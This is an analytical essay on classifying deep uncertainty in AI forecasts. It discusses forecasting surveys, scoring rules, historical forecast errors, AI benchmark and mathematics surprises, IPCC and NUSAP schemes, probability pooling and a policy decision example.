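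### Votes in place of outcomes

When no suitable proxy exists, researchers can score forecasts against opinions instead of events. FRI plans to do this in 2030, using the LEAP panel's votes on its three scenarios. Such a vote does not show whether the panel is right, so if most members share a mistake, the forecasters who predicted that mistake will get the best scores.

We can't infer what a forecaster believes about AI from the vote share they predict. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal points out that two people may both predict that half the panel will vote for rapid progress. One might think rapid progress is 50% likely and trust the panel to recognise it, while the other thinks the panel will vote at random whatever happens.

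The best answer even depends on the scoring rule. titotal describes someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects most, but not all, of the panel to judge correctly. If the score depends on the squared error, as it does in LEAP, this person should predict that 35% of the panel will vote for rapid progress. If it depends on the absolute error, they should predict 20%. The predictions differ because the mean of the possible vote shares minimizes the expected squared error, while the median minimizes the expected absolute error.

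Ezra Karger of FRI defended the approach with the example of a stubborn expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Asking how other experts will vote separates the panel's view from that expert's. titotal agrees with the argument for asking questions that can be scored, but would also ask directly for the probability of rapid progress.

The choice of panel can also cause a problem. Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether AI would cause two deadly or costly incidents, the second larger than the first. An incident counted only if more than 80% of a chosen panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy, the study's funder, believed it would not have happened without recent AI. A sceptic who distrusted the panel would have had to forecast its judgment as well as the incidents.

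### Predicting other forecasters

Researchers can avoid waiting for a vote by scoring each forecaster against other people's current forecasts, as the 2022 persuasion tournament did for its long-run questions. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide people with good forecasting records into two separate groups and base each person's prize on how closely they predict the other group's median forecast. If people expect the other group to work hard and report honestly, their best guess of its median should be their own best guess of the truth.

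The argument depends on how much effort forecasters make. The paper describes three hypothetical forecasters who win a prize if they give the same figure for deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. Each answer is stable because nobody gains by changing theirs alone. If everyone knows that one of the three always does the careful modelling, and that it always leads to 500 million, only that answer remains stable.

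The researchers tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They were each told, at random, that their prizes would depend on accuracy, on closeness to superforecasters' answers, or on luck alone. The first two groups' central forecasts were about equally accurate, and both beat those of the group whose prizes depended on luck. Across each person's whole range of forecasts, people rewarded for closeness did slightly worse than those rewarded for accuracy.

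This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder, but much weaker evidence that it produces accurate forecasts for 2100, because everyone in the experiment could look up recent cases and prices. Two groups without such information may agree on a figure that bears little relation to what happens.

A second study by Karger and colleagues shows that forecasters can agree and still be wrong. In summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated American deaths from COVID-19 under various policies. The teams ranked the policies' effects on deaths that year very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast, assuming no sudden policy change, was 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the actual number was just under 379,000. Someone who had privately expected 379,000 would have earned a better score by reporting a number closer to everyone else's.

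People with unusual information face the same temptation. The researchers suggest large teams, because someone else is then likely to find the information too. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding an article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. Larger teams do not help when the disagreement comes from an unusual model of the world that the others have seen and rejected.

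After the COVID-19 study, 12 of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. Such differences may be tolerable when the groups think alike. But in the 2022 persuasion tournament, a superforecaster who put extinction from AI at 0.38% could have earned a high score by correctly predicting that the experts would say 3%, without finding their arguments any more convincing. An analyst looking for deep uncertainty should therefore measure disagreement from the forecasts people give as their own, and use their predictions of each other only to check how well the groups understand one another.

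## Whether the signs predicted past forecasting errors

If the signs are useful, past forecasts should have been less accurate where the signs were present. Economics has the longest record for checking this, because economists have published forecasts of growth and inflation for decades and usually learn the outcome within a year or two. That record mostly concerns one sign, disagreement among forecasters.

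### Disagreement among economists

Many studies of inflation use the spread of forecasters' best guesses as a measure of uncertainty. *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (Zarnowitz and Lambros 1992, first published in 1987) tested this practice. It used an American survey that asked professional forecasters for a best guess and also for the probability of each of several ranges, such as inflation between 9.0% and 9.9%. These answers made it possible to compare the disagreement among forecasters with each forecaster's own uncertainty. The main sample was 80 people who had each answered at least 12 of the quarterly surveys between 1968 and 1981.

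The link between forecasters' disagreement and their stated uncertainty was mostly positive but weak. Of the 12 correlations, ten were positive and five were significant at the 1% level. Where the relationship was clear, one extra percentage point of disagreement usually went with only 0.1 to 0.3 points of extra stated uncertainty. Zarnowitz and Lambros suggest that forecasters may watch each other more closely when the future is especially unclear, because nobody wants to make a large error alone. Their forecasts would then cluster when a wide spread would be most useful as a warning.

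A comparison with a second survey, run by the newspaper columnist Joseph Livingston, gave a stronger result. Disagreement about inflation in his survey had a correlation of more than 0.8 with the uncertainty stated in the first survey, but there were only 13 yearly observations.

These tests concern how unsure forecasters felt, but people can feel sure and be wrong. The table uses averages that Zarnowitz and Lambros report to make a rough comparison with actual errors for inflation forecasts from 1969 to 1981, in percentage points. Disagreement is the standard deviation of the forecasters' best guesses, stated uncertainty is the average standard deviation of their individual probability distributions, and the last column is the typical (root-mean-square) error of the group's average guess.

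| Time left until the end of the forecast year | Disagreement | Stated uncertainty | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4½ months | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.5 |
| 7½ months | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.9 |
| 10½ months | 0.68 | 0.90 | 1.3 |
| 13½ months | 0.70 | 0.86 | 1.9 |

At the longest range, the typical error was more than twice the forecasters' stated uncertainty and almost three times their disagreement. Most of the errors were underestimates, so the forecasters were making the same mistake. For the total value of national output, the typical error stayed between 1.2 and 1.4 points at every range, although disagreement rose from 0.4 to 1.1 points as the range lengthened.

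Averages over 13 years can't show whether the years with the most disagreement also had the largest errors. An earlier study by Bomberger and Frazer came closer to testing this and found that inflation forecasters disagreed more after a run of large errors. Zarnowitz and Lambros consider the result inconclusive, partly because errors in that survey tended to persist from one forecast to the next. Even if the result holds, it is less useful than evidence that disagreement rises before large errors.

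Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, explain when the shortcut should work. They divide each forecaster's error into a part peculiar to that person and a part that everyone shares, caused by shocks to the whole economy. This leads to a simple sum:

uncertainty = disagreement + expected variance of the shared shocks.

Lahiri and Sheng conclude that how reliably disagreement measures uncertainty depends on how stable conditions are and how far ahead people are forecasting. They found direct support for this in the probabilities given by American professional forecasters. To illustrate the effect of stability with invented numbers, suppose disagreement contributes a variance of 1. In a calm period, shared shocks add 0.5, so disagreement makes up two thirds of the uncertainty. In a turbulent period, they add 9, so disagreement makes up only a tenth, even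 though the forecasters are as far apart as before.

The last term in the sum is what forecasters expect, so it is too small if they all underestimate the coming shocks. This seems to have happened with inflation in the 1970s. AI progress can cause the same kind of error, because an unexpectedly good model surprises everyone who forecast its scores.

### A programming test and a measure of task length

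In November and December 2025, the LEAP panel forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

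The benchmark's problems change over time, so models may score lower on later sets, but the institute says the question will resolve at 33% or more. The error also looks smaller when counted in problems rather than percentage points. A reader commented that the set had 15 hard problems. When the panel made its forecasts, each of the four best models had solved just one, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 later solved five. The median expert's forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, which was about three too low.

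Disagreement was visible beforehand, since a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030. The other signs were weak or absent, because earlier benchmarks provided comparable cases and the answer was due within about a year. Those cases also suggested the right correction, as the institute had reported two months earlier that forecasters had underestimated progress on older benchmarks. It looks like forecasters could have reduced this error by using that record.

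Forecasts of METR's task-length measure gave even less warning. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, close to the superforecasters' 3.5 and the public's 3. METR's May result of 3 hours 6 minutes had already passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two. This made the experts' forecast look too low, though it did not prove them wrong. Comparing the groups' medians would have given no reason to expect that.

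The groups disagreed more about when AI would manage eight-hour tasks, with median dates of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. People can therefore agree about a measure over eight months but disagree by nine years about when it will reach a level less than three times as high.

### Famous problems in mathematics

The largest surprise was in mathematics. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the typical forecast was that AI would take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. In August and September 2025, 277 experts on the LEAP panel answered a broader question that also counted AI "substantially" assisting in a solution. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

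About a year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of about 10,000 AI agents had resolved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents proved that the equations allow a smoothly driven fluid to develop a point where its speed becomes infinite. This took them 88 hours, and another model spent 17 more writing the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* stresses how much the agents drew on a strategy that two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed over several years.

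A second problem was solved on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes him as saying he found the proof "working with Claude", Anthropic's language model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked the proof. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on 20 November, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

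This question had shown several signs of deep uncertainty. LEAP's experts had split sharply over the chance of a solution by 2040, and the 2023 survey's forecasts for its milestones had shifted with the response format. Reference classes also conflicted. Davidson's figure that mathematicians solve about one famous conjecture in 170 each year implies a probability of about 3.5% that at least one of six open problems will be solved in any given year. Someone who started from the speed at which AI was mastering other tests in mathematics would have expected a much higher probability. The remaining signs were weaker. No formal models competed, and evidence was likely to arrive before 2040, since the panel was also forecasting scores on a benchmark of research-level mathematics.

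This seems to be a success for the signs, but the size of the error depends on which forecast is scored. A common score for a probability is its squared distance from the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. For the same event, the panel's forecast of 60% by 2040 scores 0.16, better than a 50% forecast, while its forecast of 20% by 2030 scores 0.64, much worse. One outcome also doesn't refute a forecast of 20%, because events with that probability should happen one time in five.

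The terms of the question also matter. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) asks when an AI working independently will settle a Millennium problem and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% probability of a date before 2030. Alpöge's proof would not qualify, because he worked with the AI. The Navier–Stokes proof would qualify only if a journal publishes it and the agents count as independent of the people who directed them.

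### The 2022 tournament and a survey that did better

In the persuasion tournament of 2022, experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about extinction but were about equally accurate on the questions that resolved by mid-2025. According to a later summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, both groups underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

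An analyst could not have predicted the groups' shared error about 2025 from their disagreement about 2100, and might even have been reassured that they often agreed about AI's near-term progress.

Other forecasters have made the same mistake about speed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had expected progress to be much slower than it was, AI experts somewhat slower, and the leaders of AI companies slightly faster. He says his own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow.

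The survey of forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI reviewed had more mixed results. The AI Futures Project reports that the median forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low for AI companies' revenue and too high for how important the public would consider AI. Two of the project's own staff made their least accurate forecasts on RE-Bench, where they expected faster progress than occurred. Forecasts are therefore often too low, but not always, and raising all of these would have made some less accurate.

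The misses are also related, because if AI improves faster than people expect, it will beat forecasts for programming, mathematics and task length at once. By the formula given earlier for related models, five forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much evidence as 1.7 independent ones. People also write more about striking misses than about forecasts that came true, so the known cases probably exaggerate how often forecasters fail.

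### Why an error does not prove deep uncertainty

A forecast can be wrong even when the uncertainty is not deep. The LiveCodeBench error resembles the bias in The Weather Channel's rain forecasts because the question was well posed, observers could agree on the answer, and forecasters could use the result to improve their next attempt. Uncertainty is deep when people cannot agree on how to correct their forecasts, for example because they dispute whether a high test score is evidence of AI's effect on the economy.

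An accurate forecast does not rule out deep uncertainty. If experts with incompatible models give 10%, 50% and 90%, at least one of them will look accurate whatever happens. Only a long series of forecasts could show whether that expert had the right model or was lucky.

Comparing raw scores can mislead an analyst even when the series is long. Suppose half the experts give an event a 10% chance and half give it 90%. Their average forecast is 50%, which scores 0.25 whatever happens. If all the experts instead give 90% and are well calibrated, their average score is 0.09. Forecasts on questions with wide disagreement will tend to score worse simply because averaging opposed views produces probabilities near 50%, which score poorly even when perfectly calibrated.

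A fairer test is whether errors were larger than the forecasters themselves expected. The expected score for a probability p is p × (1 − p). An analyst can compare the average expected score with the average actual score, separately for questions with and without a given sign. If actual scores are well above expected ones only for questions with the sign, the sign has identified questions on which people's probabilities are untrustworthy. The inflation forecasts of the 1970s would fail this kind of test, since the typical error at the longest range was more than twice the stated uncertainty. To run the test properly for AI, researchers would need hundreds of resolved questions, with the signs recorded before the answers were known.

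### Only early answers can be checked

Researchers can score only the questions that have resolved, and these are the least likely to be deeply uncertain. For example, a list might contain 50 deeply uncertain questions and 50 ordinary ones. If 4 of the deeply uncertain questions and 40 of the ordinary ones resolve within five years, only 9% of the questions that researchers can score are deeply uncertain. A sign could work very well on the other 46 deeply uncertain questions, but researchers could not yet show that it did.

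The problem is worst for the sign that a question lacks an early observation. Almost by definition, no early check can include such a question, so its absence from the record of errors is not evidence either way about whether forecasts for 2100 are good.

Early checks also distort the results of questions with a deadline. Whether AI would help solve a Millennium problem by 2040 could be answered "yes" in 2026, but not "no" until 2040. Suppose ten milestones each have a 60% chance of happening by 2040, and forecasters correctly say so. If one happens by the end of 2026, the only resolved question is a "yes", which makes the forecasters look far too cautious. Records such as the best score on a benchmark have a similar bias because they can only rise, so an early result can only show that a forecast was too low.

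Fixed dates remove this bias if researchers score every question that falls due, including those where nothing happened. LEAP has asked about the ends of 2026, 2027 and 2030, which will make a more balanced check possible. Researchers will still have to extrapolate from a few years to several decades, and the inflation forecasts suggest that disagreement may become a worse guide to error as the forecast period gets longer. Their typical error was about 1.5 times the disagreement with 4½ months left in the forecast year, and about 2.7 times with 13½ months left.

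## Classifying a question from all five signs

Disagreement alone may be a poor guide over long periods, so anyone classifying a question about 2050 or 2100 also needs the other signs. Several of the five signs often have the same cause, so calling a question deeply uncertain because it shows, say, four of them could count the same evidence more than once.

Wide disagreement and framing effects both come from surveys, and both can occur because people lack firm beliefs. An ambiguous question can also cause both, even when everyone has a firm belief. In the invented example earlier, wide disagreement doubled the odds of deep uncertainty. Suppose a framing effect on its own would also double them. If the two signs were independent, finding both would multiply the odds by four and raise the probability of deep uncertainty from 50% to 80%. But suppose that among questions with wide disagreement,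 framing effects appear on 90% of the deeply uncertain ones and 75% of the ordinary ones. The framing effect then multiplies the odds by only 1.2, and the two signs together raise the probability from 50% to about 71%.

A missing reference class can make models conflict. Growth models disagree about a fully automated economy partly because there is no past economy from which to estimate how easily machines would substitute for labour. An analyst who counts the missing reference class and the conflicting models as two signs is counting the same gap in the evidence twice. A missing proxy also helps prolong disagreement, because there is no new evidence to resolve it.

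Counting the signs also leaves out any good evidence that remains. Catastrophic asteroid impacts, for example, lack comparable past cases, but astronomers can still get a usable probability from a physical model. After going through all five signs, the analyst should ask whether any basis remains for a probability that most informed people would accept.

### An order of work

Mistakes in the early steps spoil the later ones, so the order matters:

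1. Fix the wording, including the date, the source that will settle the answer, any assumptions and the decision the forecast is for. The verdict will apply only to this version of the question.
2. Test other wordings. If people misunderstand the question, the analyst can rewrite it before running a full survey, and won't mistake confusion for disagreement.
3. Measure the spread of forecasts within each group of experts, then let the experts argue and measure it again.
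4. Compare formal models and past cases together. For each input that the modellers dispute, ask whether any past data could settle it. If not, treat the conflict between models and the lack of past cases as one sign.
5. Look for a near-term proxy. The analyst has to know what people disagree about before choosing an observation that bears on it.
6. Write down the verdict with its reasons, its date and the events that would reopen it.

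A question's title can suggest much deeper uncertainty than its full wording does. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a Metaculus question about whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters together gave this a 96% probability. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with that figure because the full wording defines a match by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They think this definition is too weak to matter much for policy.

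Nordström (2021), in *AI under great uncertainty*, argues that public policy decisions about AI are greatly uncertain because the definition of AI is vague, its effects are hard to foresee and the technology changes faster than the rules. That may be a good reason to make policies easy to revise, but a label for the whole subject doesn't help anyone decide whether to trust a particular forecast, because it covers both next year's test scores and the survival of humanity.

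For the third step, people should write down their forecasts before they talk. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives climate scientists this advice because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. An analyst who measures the spread of forecasts only after a discussion might find agreement that the discussion created.

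For the last step, Sarma and colleagues suggest concrete triggers for reassessing assumptions about AI timelines, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. An analyst could attach triggers like these to any verdict that depends on slow progress.

### The IPCC's grid of evidence and agreement

Climate scientists already have a scheme that combines several of these signs. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask the IPCC's author teams to rate each finding on two scales. The teams rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and the agreement as low, medium or high. The two scales form a grid of nine cells.

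The cell limits what a team may report. With robust evidence and high agreement, the team gives a probability or one of five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". With only one of the two, it gives a probability or confidence level if possible, and otherwise reports only its ratings of evidence and agreement. With limited evidence and low agreement, it reports only those ratings. Mastrandrea and colleagues also forbid teams to use "about as likely as not", which means a probability of 33% to 66%, to say that they don't know.

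The guidance lists six levels of precision for describing a quantity. At the lowest, scientists understand the processes too poorly to give even a level of confidence. Above that, they may know only the direction of a change, then its order of magnitude, then a range, then a probability, and finally a full probability distribution. This scale is more useful than just classifying a question as deeply uncertain or not, because people who cannot agree on the size of an effect may still agree on its direction.

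The grid can also expose a shared mistake, because agreement does not raise the rating for evidence. The studies of the Channel Tunnel's traffic might have scored high on agreement, but a team that checked their evidence about cheap airlines would have found very little.

To use the grid on AI, researchers would need a panel that includes people from the rival camps, chosen before anyone knows the verdict, and a rule for what counts as independent evidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues consider evidence most robust when several independent lines of high-quality work agree, but five surveys of overlapping groups of experts are not independent of one another. The panel would also have to work fast. IPCC assessments take years, and Sarma and colleagues argue that even annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s.

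### Scoring the origin of a number

Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, who study the use of science in policy, proposed a different scheme in their 1990 book *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy*. They called it NUSAP, after the five things that should accompany a quantity: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. For a growth forecast, the numeral might be 2.5, the unit per cent a year, and the spread plus or minus 1.5. The assessment is an overall judgment of how reliable the figure is. The pedigree describes how people produced it, with a score from 0 to 4 on each of several criteria. This is the version for research findings, in slightly simplified wording:

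| Score | Theory | Data | Acceptance by peers | Agreement in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Established theory | Experiments | Total | All but cranks |
| 3 | Model based on theory | Historical or field data | High | All but rebels |
| 2 | Computational model | Calculated data | Medium | Competing schools |
| 1 | Statistical processing | Educated guesses | Low | Field in its infancy |
| 0 | Definitions only | Uneducated guesses | None | No opinion |

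Analysts should report these scores separately. A forecast with scores of 3, 3, 2 and 0 has the same average as one with four scores of 2, but if the 0 is for data, the first forecast is based on guesswork.

NUSAP suits models whose inputs people can score one at a time. In Acemoglu's formula for AI's effect on productivity, replacing his estimate of the share of exposed tasks with Aghion and Bunel's triples the result. If that input also had a low pedigree, it would be the first to study, ahead of low-pedigree inputs that hardly affect the result.

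The criteria would need changes before anyone used them on AI. Historical data scores a 3, but two centuries of growth statistics are weak evidence about an economy in which machines do the research. AI forecasts therefore need a separate score for how closely the conditions behind the data match those in the question. Later users of NUSAP added criteria that would also help, such as how well a measured quantity represents the one of interest, which is a constant problem with benchmarks. Forecasters should not score their own forecasts, and they would have to explain where their numbers came from, because pedigree can't be scored from a percentage alone.

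### Three questions about AI

The table applies the five signs to three questions as of December 2026. The benchmark is METR's estimate of the longest software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success. For growth, the table uses the average for 2045 to 2049, because a single year could fall in a recession.

| Sign | METR task length at the end of 2027 | US economic growth around 2050 | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 |
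|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Small for forecasts some months ahead | Modest overall, much larger if AI progress is rapid | Wide, and on similar questions it survived months of argument |
| Conflicting models | Trend lines differ mainly in their numbers | Sharp conflict if AI takes over research | No trusted model to compare |
| Changes with wording | Little room for it, as METR sets the measure | Scenarios change the answer, but they also change the question | Not tested on this question, but enormous for human extinction |
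| Past cases | Earlier results on the same measure | Long record of growth, but none with such AI | Classes conflict by a factor of over 1,000 for extinction |
| Early observation | New results within months | Yearly statistics, which so far fit rival models | The best indicators settle little |
| **Verdict** | **Ordinary uncertainty** | **Mixed** | **Deep uncertainty** |

A forecast can still be wrong when the question is classified as ordinary uncertainty. In spring 2026, before the Forecasting Research Institute had closed its survey, one new model nearly reached the level that experts had forecast for the end of the year. But within weeks, forecasters could see that they were probably wrong, and they knew how to correct the forecast.

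In the last column, there is too little evidence to tell whether two of the signs are present. Nobody has compared rival models of an AI catastrophe, because there are no trusted ones. Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations that forecasters gave in the 2022 persuasion tournament and found speculation in place of quantitative models. An analyst who recorded "no conflict between models" would be mistaking a lack of evidence for a reassuring result. Past data doesn't help either. titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe today's AI, not the future systems that worry people.

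### Why a stable median is not enough

The LEAP panel answered this catastrophe question between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) counts an event as a catastrophe if it kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. These were the median experts' probabilities that AI would directly cause one:

| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
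|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The uncertainty wouldn't become ordinary even if LEAP repeated the survey every year and always got 2% and 10%. These figures look usable because they rise steadily over time, and 10% is close to the 12% that AI experts gave for a similar question in 2022.

A median doesn't show how far apart people's answers are. Answers of 0.01%, 0.1%, 2%, 20% and 50% have the same median as five answers of 2%. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, but a quarter of the experts said 12% or more and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

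A forecast can also be stable for opposite reasons. The probability of rolling a six stays at one in six because everyone knows how dice work. A forecast for 2100 may stay at 2% because people have seen nothing they regard as evidence, or because 2% feels suitable for a serious but unlikely event. An analyst who sees only an unchanging median can't tell which is the cause.

Respondents may not all have answered the same question, either. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two thirds of the risk of such a catastrophe this century to AI. Those who gave AI a larger share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without AI is hard to imagine. Others treated the main dangers from other sources as separate. The two groups might agree on how likely a war or an engineered disease involving AI was, but disagree about whether to blame AI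 for it.

A possible proxy is a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a one in four chance that it comes by 2031, which multiplies to roughly 16% by 2031. But it is unclear how such a disaster would change forecasts of the larger catastrophe. Some forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, so they might find a smaller disaster partly reassuring.

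In their written explanations, both optimistic and pessimistic experts agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. In the IPCC's terms, they know the direction of the effect but not its size. That is enough to support some decisions, even though the probability remains deeply uncertain.

### A verdict that depends on a condition

The growth question has a mixed verdict because its uncertainty is concentrated in one scenario, rapid AI progress by 2030. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend judging cause and effect separately when one finding depends on another. Here the cause is rapid AI progress, and Karger and colleagues report that economists gave it a 14% chance on average. The effect is what such AI would do to growth.

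Without a particular AI scenario assumed, the economists' median forecast is growth of 2.5% a year, about one percentage point above the two institutional forecasts (1.3% and 1.6%) that Karger and colleagues use for comparison. Economists could debate a gap of this size using familiar evidence about population, investment and productivity. In the rapid scenario, the 90th percentile of the economists' combined distribution is 8.4%, and some published models imply much faster growth than that.

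Suppose growth averages 2.3% outside the rapid scenario. If it averages 3.5% within it, the overall average is

0.86 × 2.3% + 0.14 × 3.5% ≈ 2.5%.

If growth in the rapid scenario is 15% instead, the overall average rises to about 4.1%. The median hardly changes, because 86% of the probability lies in the other scenarios. A planner who needs a typical outcome can therefore use a figure near 2.5%, but one who needs the average or the upper end of the range has no agreed number.

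The classification would change if people came to think rapid progress was likely. If they gave it a probability of 60%, even the median would depend mostly on what happens in the rapid scenario, and the whole question would become deeply uncertain even if economic theory stayed the same.

### Is a pooled probability always good enough?

Many Bayesians would call this classification unnecessary. In their view, a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something, so people can give one for any event, and a group can always combine its members' probabilities into one. They add that nobody who has to act can avoid probabilities. A government that refuses to spend $1 billion to remove the risk of a $100 billion loss is acting as if the risk were below 1%, even if it never states a probability.

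Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can in principle give probabilities to unique events, but they object to governments relying on the existing probabilities of human extinction from AI. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past cases, a trusted theory, or a record of good judgment. Extinction from AI has no suitable past cases or theory, they say, and a good record on elections does not show skill at forecasting extinction. A democratic government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and it cannot justify the restriction with such numbers.

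They also argue that a forecaster's record reveals almost nothing about very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, showing reliably which forecaster is better would take around a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score and around a trillion with squared error. These figures overstate the difficulty because they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions and that few of the events are rare. If both answered the same questions, all with true probabilities below 1%, something like a thousand would be enough for the logarithmic score, but nobody has a thousand settled questions that resemble human extinction.

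*P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), from the podcast Doom Debates, dismisses Narayanan and Kapoor's essay as a misunderstanding of basic Bayesian ideas. That criticism is weak because Narayanan and Kapoor object that such probabilities lack justification, not that they can't exist.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a Metaculus employee, replies more carefully that numbers make disagreements clearer, because words such as "negligible" mean different things to different people. Forecasters can also use numbers to combine confusing evidence. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Commentators contradicted each other for weeks, while the forecasters' combined probability rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February.

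This is good evidence that forecasts of unusual events can be useful, but the invasion question had a deadline about a year away and a steady supply of new evidence. A question about 2100 has neither, so the example shows little about whether a pooled probability of extinction deserves the same trust.

In the essay's illustration, one person puts the risk from AI at one in a million, thinks a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack has a 1% chance, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated figure. Nobody could have found this inconsistency if the estimates had been vague phrases. But numbers are hard to use consistently, and if a careful writer can make this mistake, survey respondents probably do too.

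Pooling also requires a rule, and people disagree about which one to use. At the end of the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's median for an existential catastrophe was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The ordinary average is about 10%. The geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of the two odds multiplied together, gives

√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.017,

or a probability of about 1.7%. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, warns that means are misleading when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. In the forum discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, one participant saw fairly good reasons to use the geometric mean of odds by default, but also a reasonable case for the simple average. A pooled probability is always available, then, but here two respectable rules give answers that differ by a factor of six.

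Defenders of imprecise probabilities would report only the range from 0.12% to 20%. They argue that a single number hides whether it came from thousands of observations or from a compromise between people who think each other badly wrong. The IPCC's 2007 report notes that a range lets decision makers decide for themselves how cautious to be. It describes two approaches to choosing with such a range, one that gives each option a single score using a modified form of expected value and another that allows for cases where people cannot rank two options.

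Bayesians can answer that they don't need a range to show how little evidence they have, because they can say how far their estimate would move if they learned something new. That distinguishes a 2% estimate based on long records from one that a single surprising result could raise to 20%. They can also point out that, according to the same IPCC report, climate policy studies that used imprecise probabilities reached conclusions consistent with those of standard methods.

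The Bayesian case is strong for one person making a private decision, but weaker for a parliament or an international body, whose members have no shared starting belief and no agreed rule for combining their probabilities. These members can treat the label of deep uncertainty as a warning that whoever chooses the rule may be choosing the policy.

### What the label changes in a decision

Suppose a government is preparing for the possibility that AI suddenly puts millions of people out of work. All the figures here are invented. A small support fund costs $10 billion now, plus $100 billion in emergency spending if the job losses happen. A large fund costs $40 billion now and needs no emergency spending. An expandable fund, with staff and legal powers ready for rapid growth, costs $24 billion now, plus $50 billion if the losses happen. Half the government's advisers give the job losses a 5%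 chance, and the other half give them 45%. The table shows each option's expected cost in billions of dollars.

| Option | If the chance is 5% | If it is 25% | If it is 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fund | 15 | 35 | 55 |
| Expandable fund | 26.5 | 36.5 | 46.5 |
| Large fund | 40 | 40 | 40 |

If the government averages its advisers' forecasts, it gets 25% and chooses the small fund. This is the right choice if 25% is a reliable figure, like an insurer's accident rate.

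If the uncertainty is deep, the government might compare regrets instead. An option's regret is how much more it costs than the best option would have. The small fund's largest regret is $15 billion, when the chance is 45% and the large fund would have been cheapest. The large fund's largest regret is $25 billion, when the chance is 5%. The expandable fund's is $11.5 billion, so a government that wants to limit its regret chooses that one. If the true chance was 25%, this choice costs an extra $1.5 billion on average.

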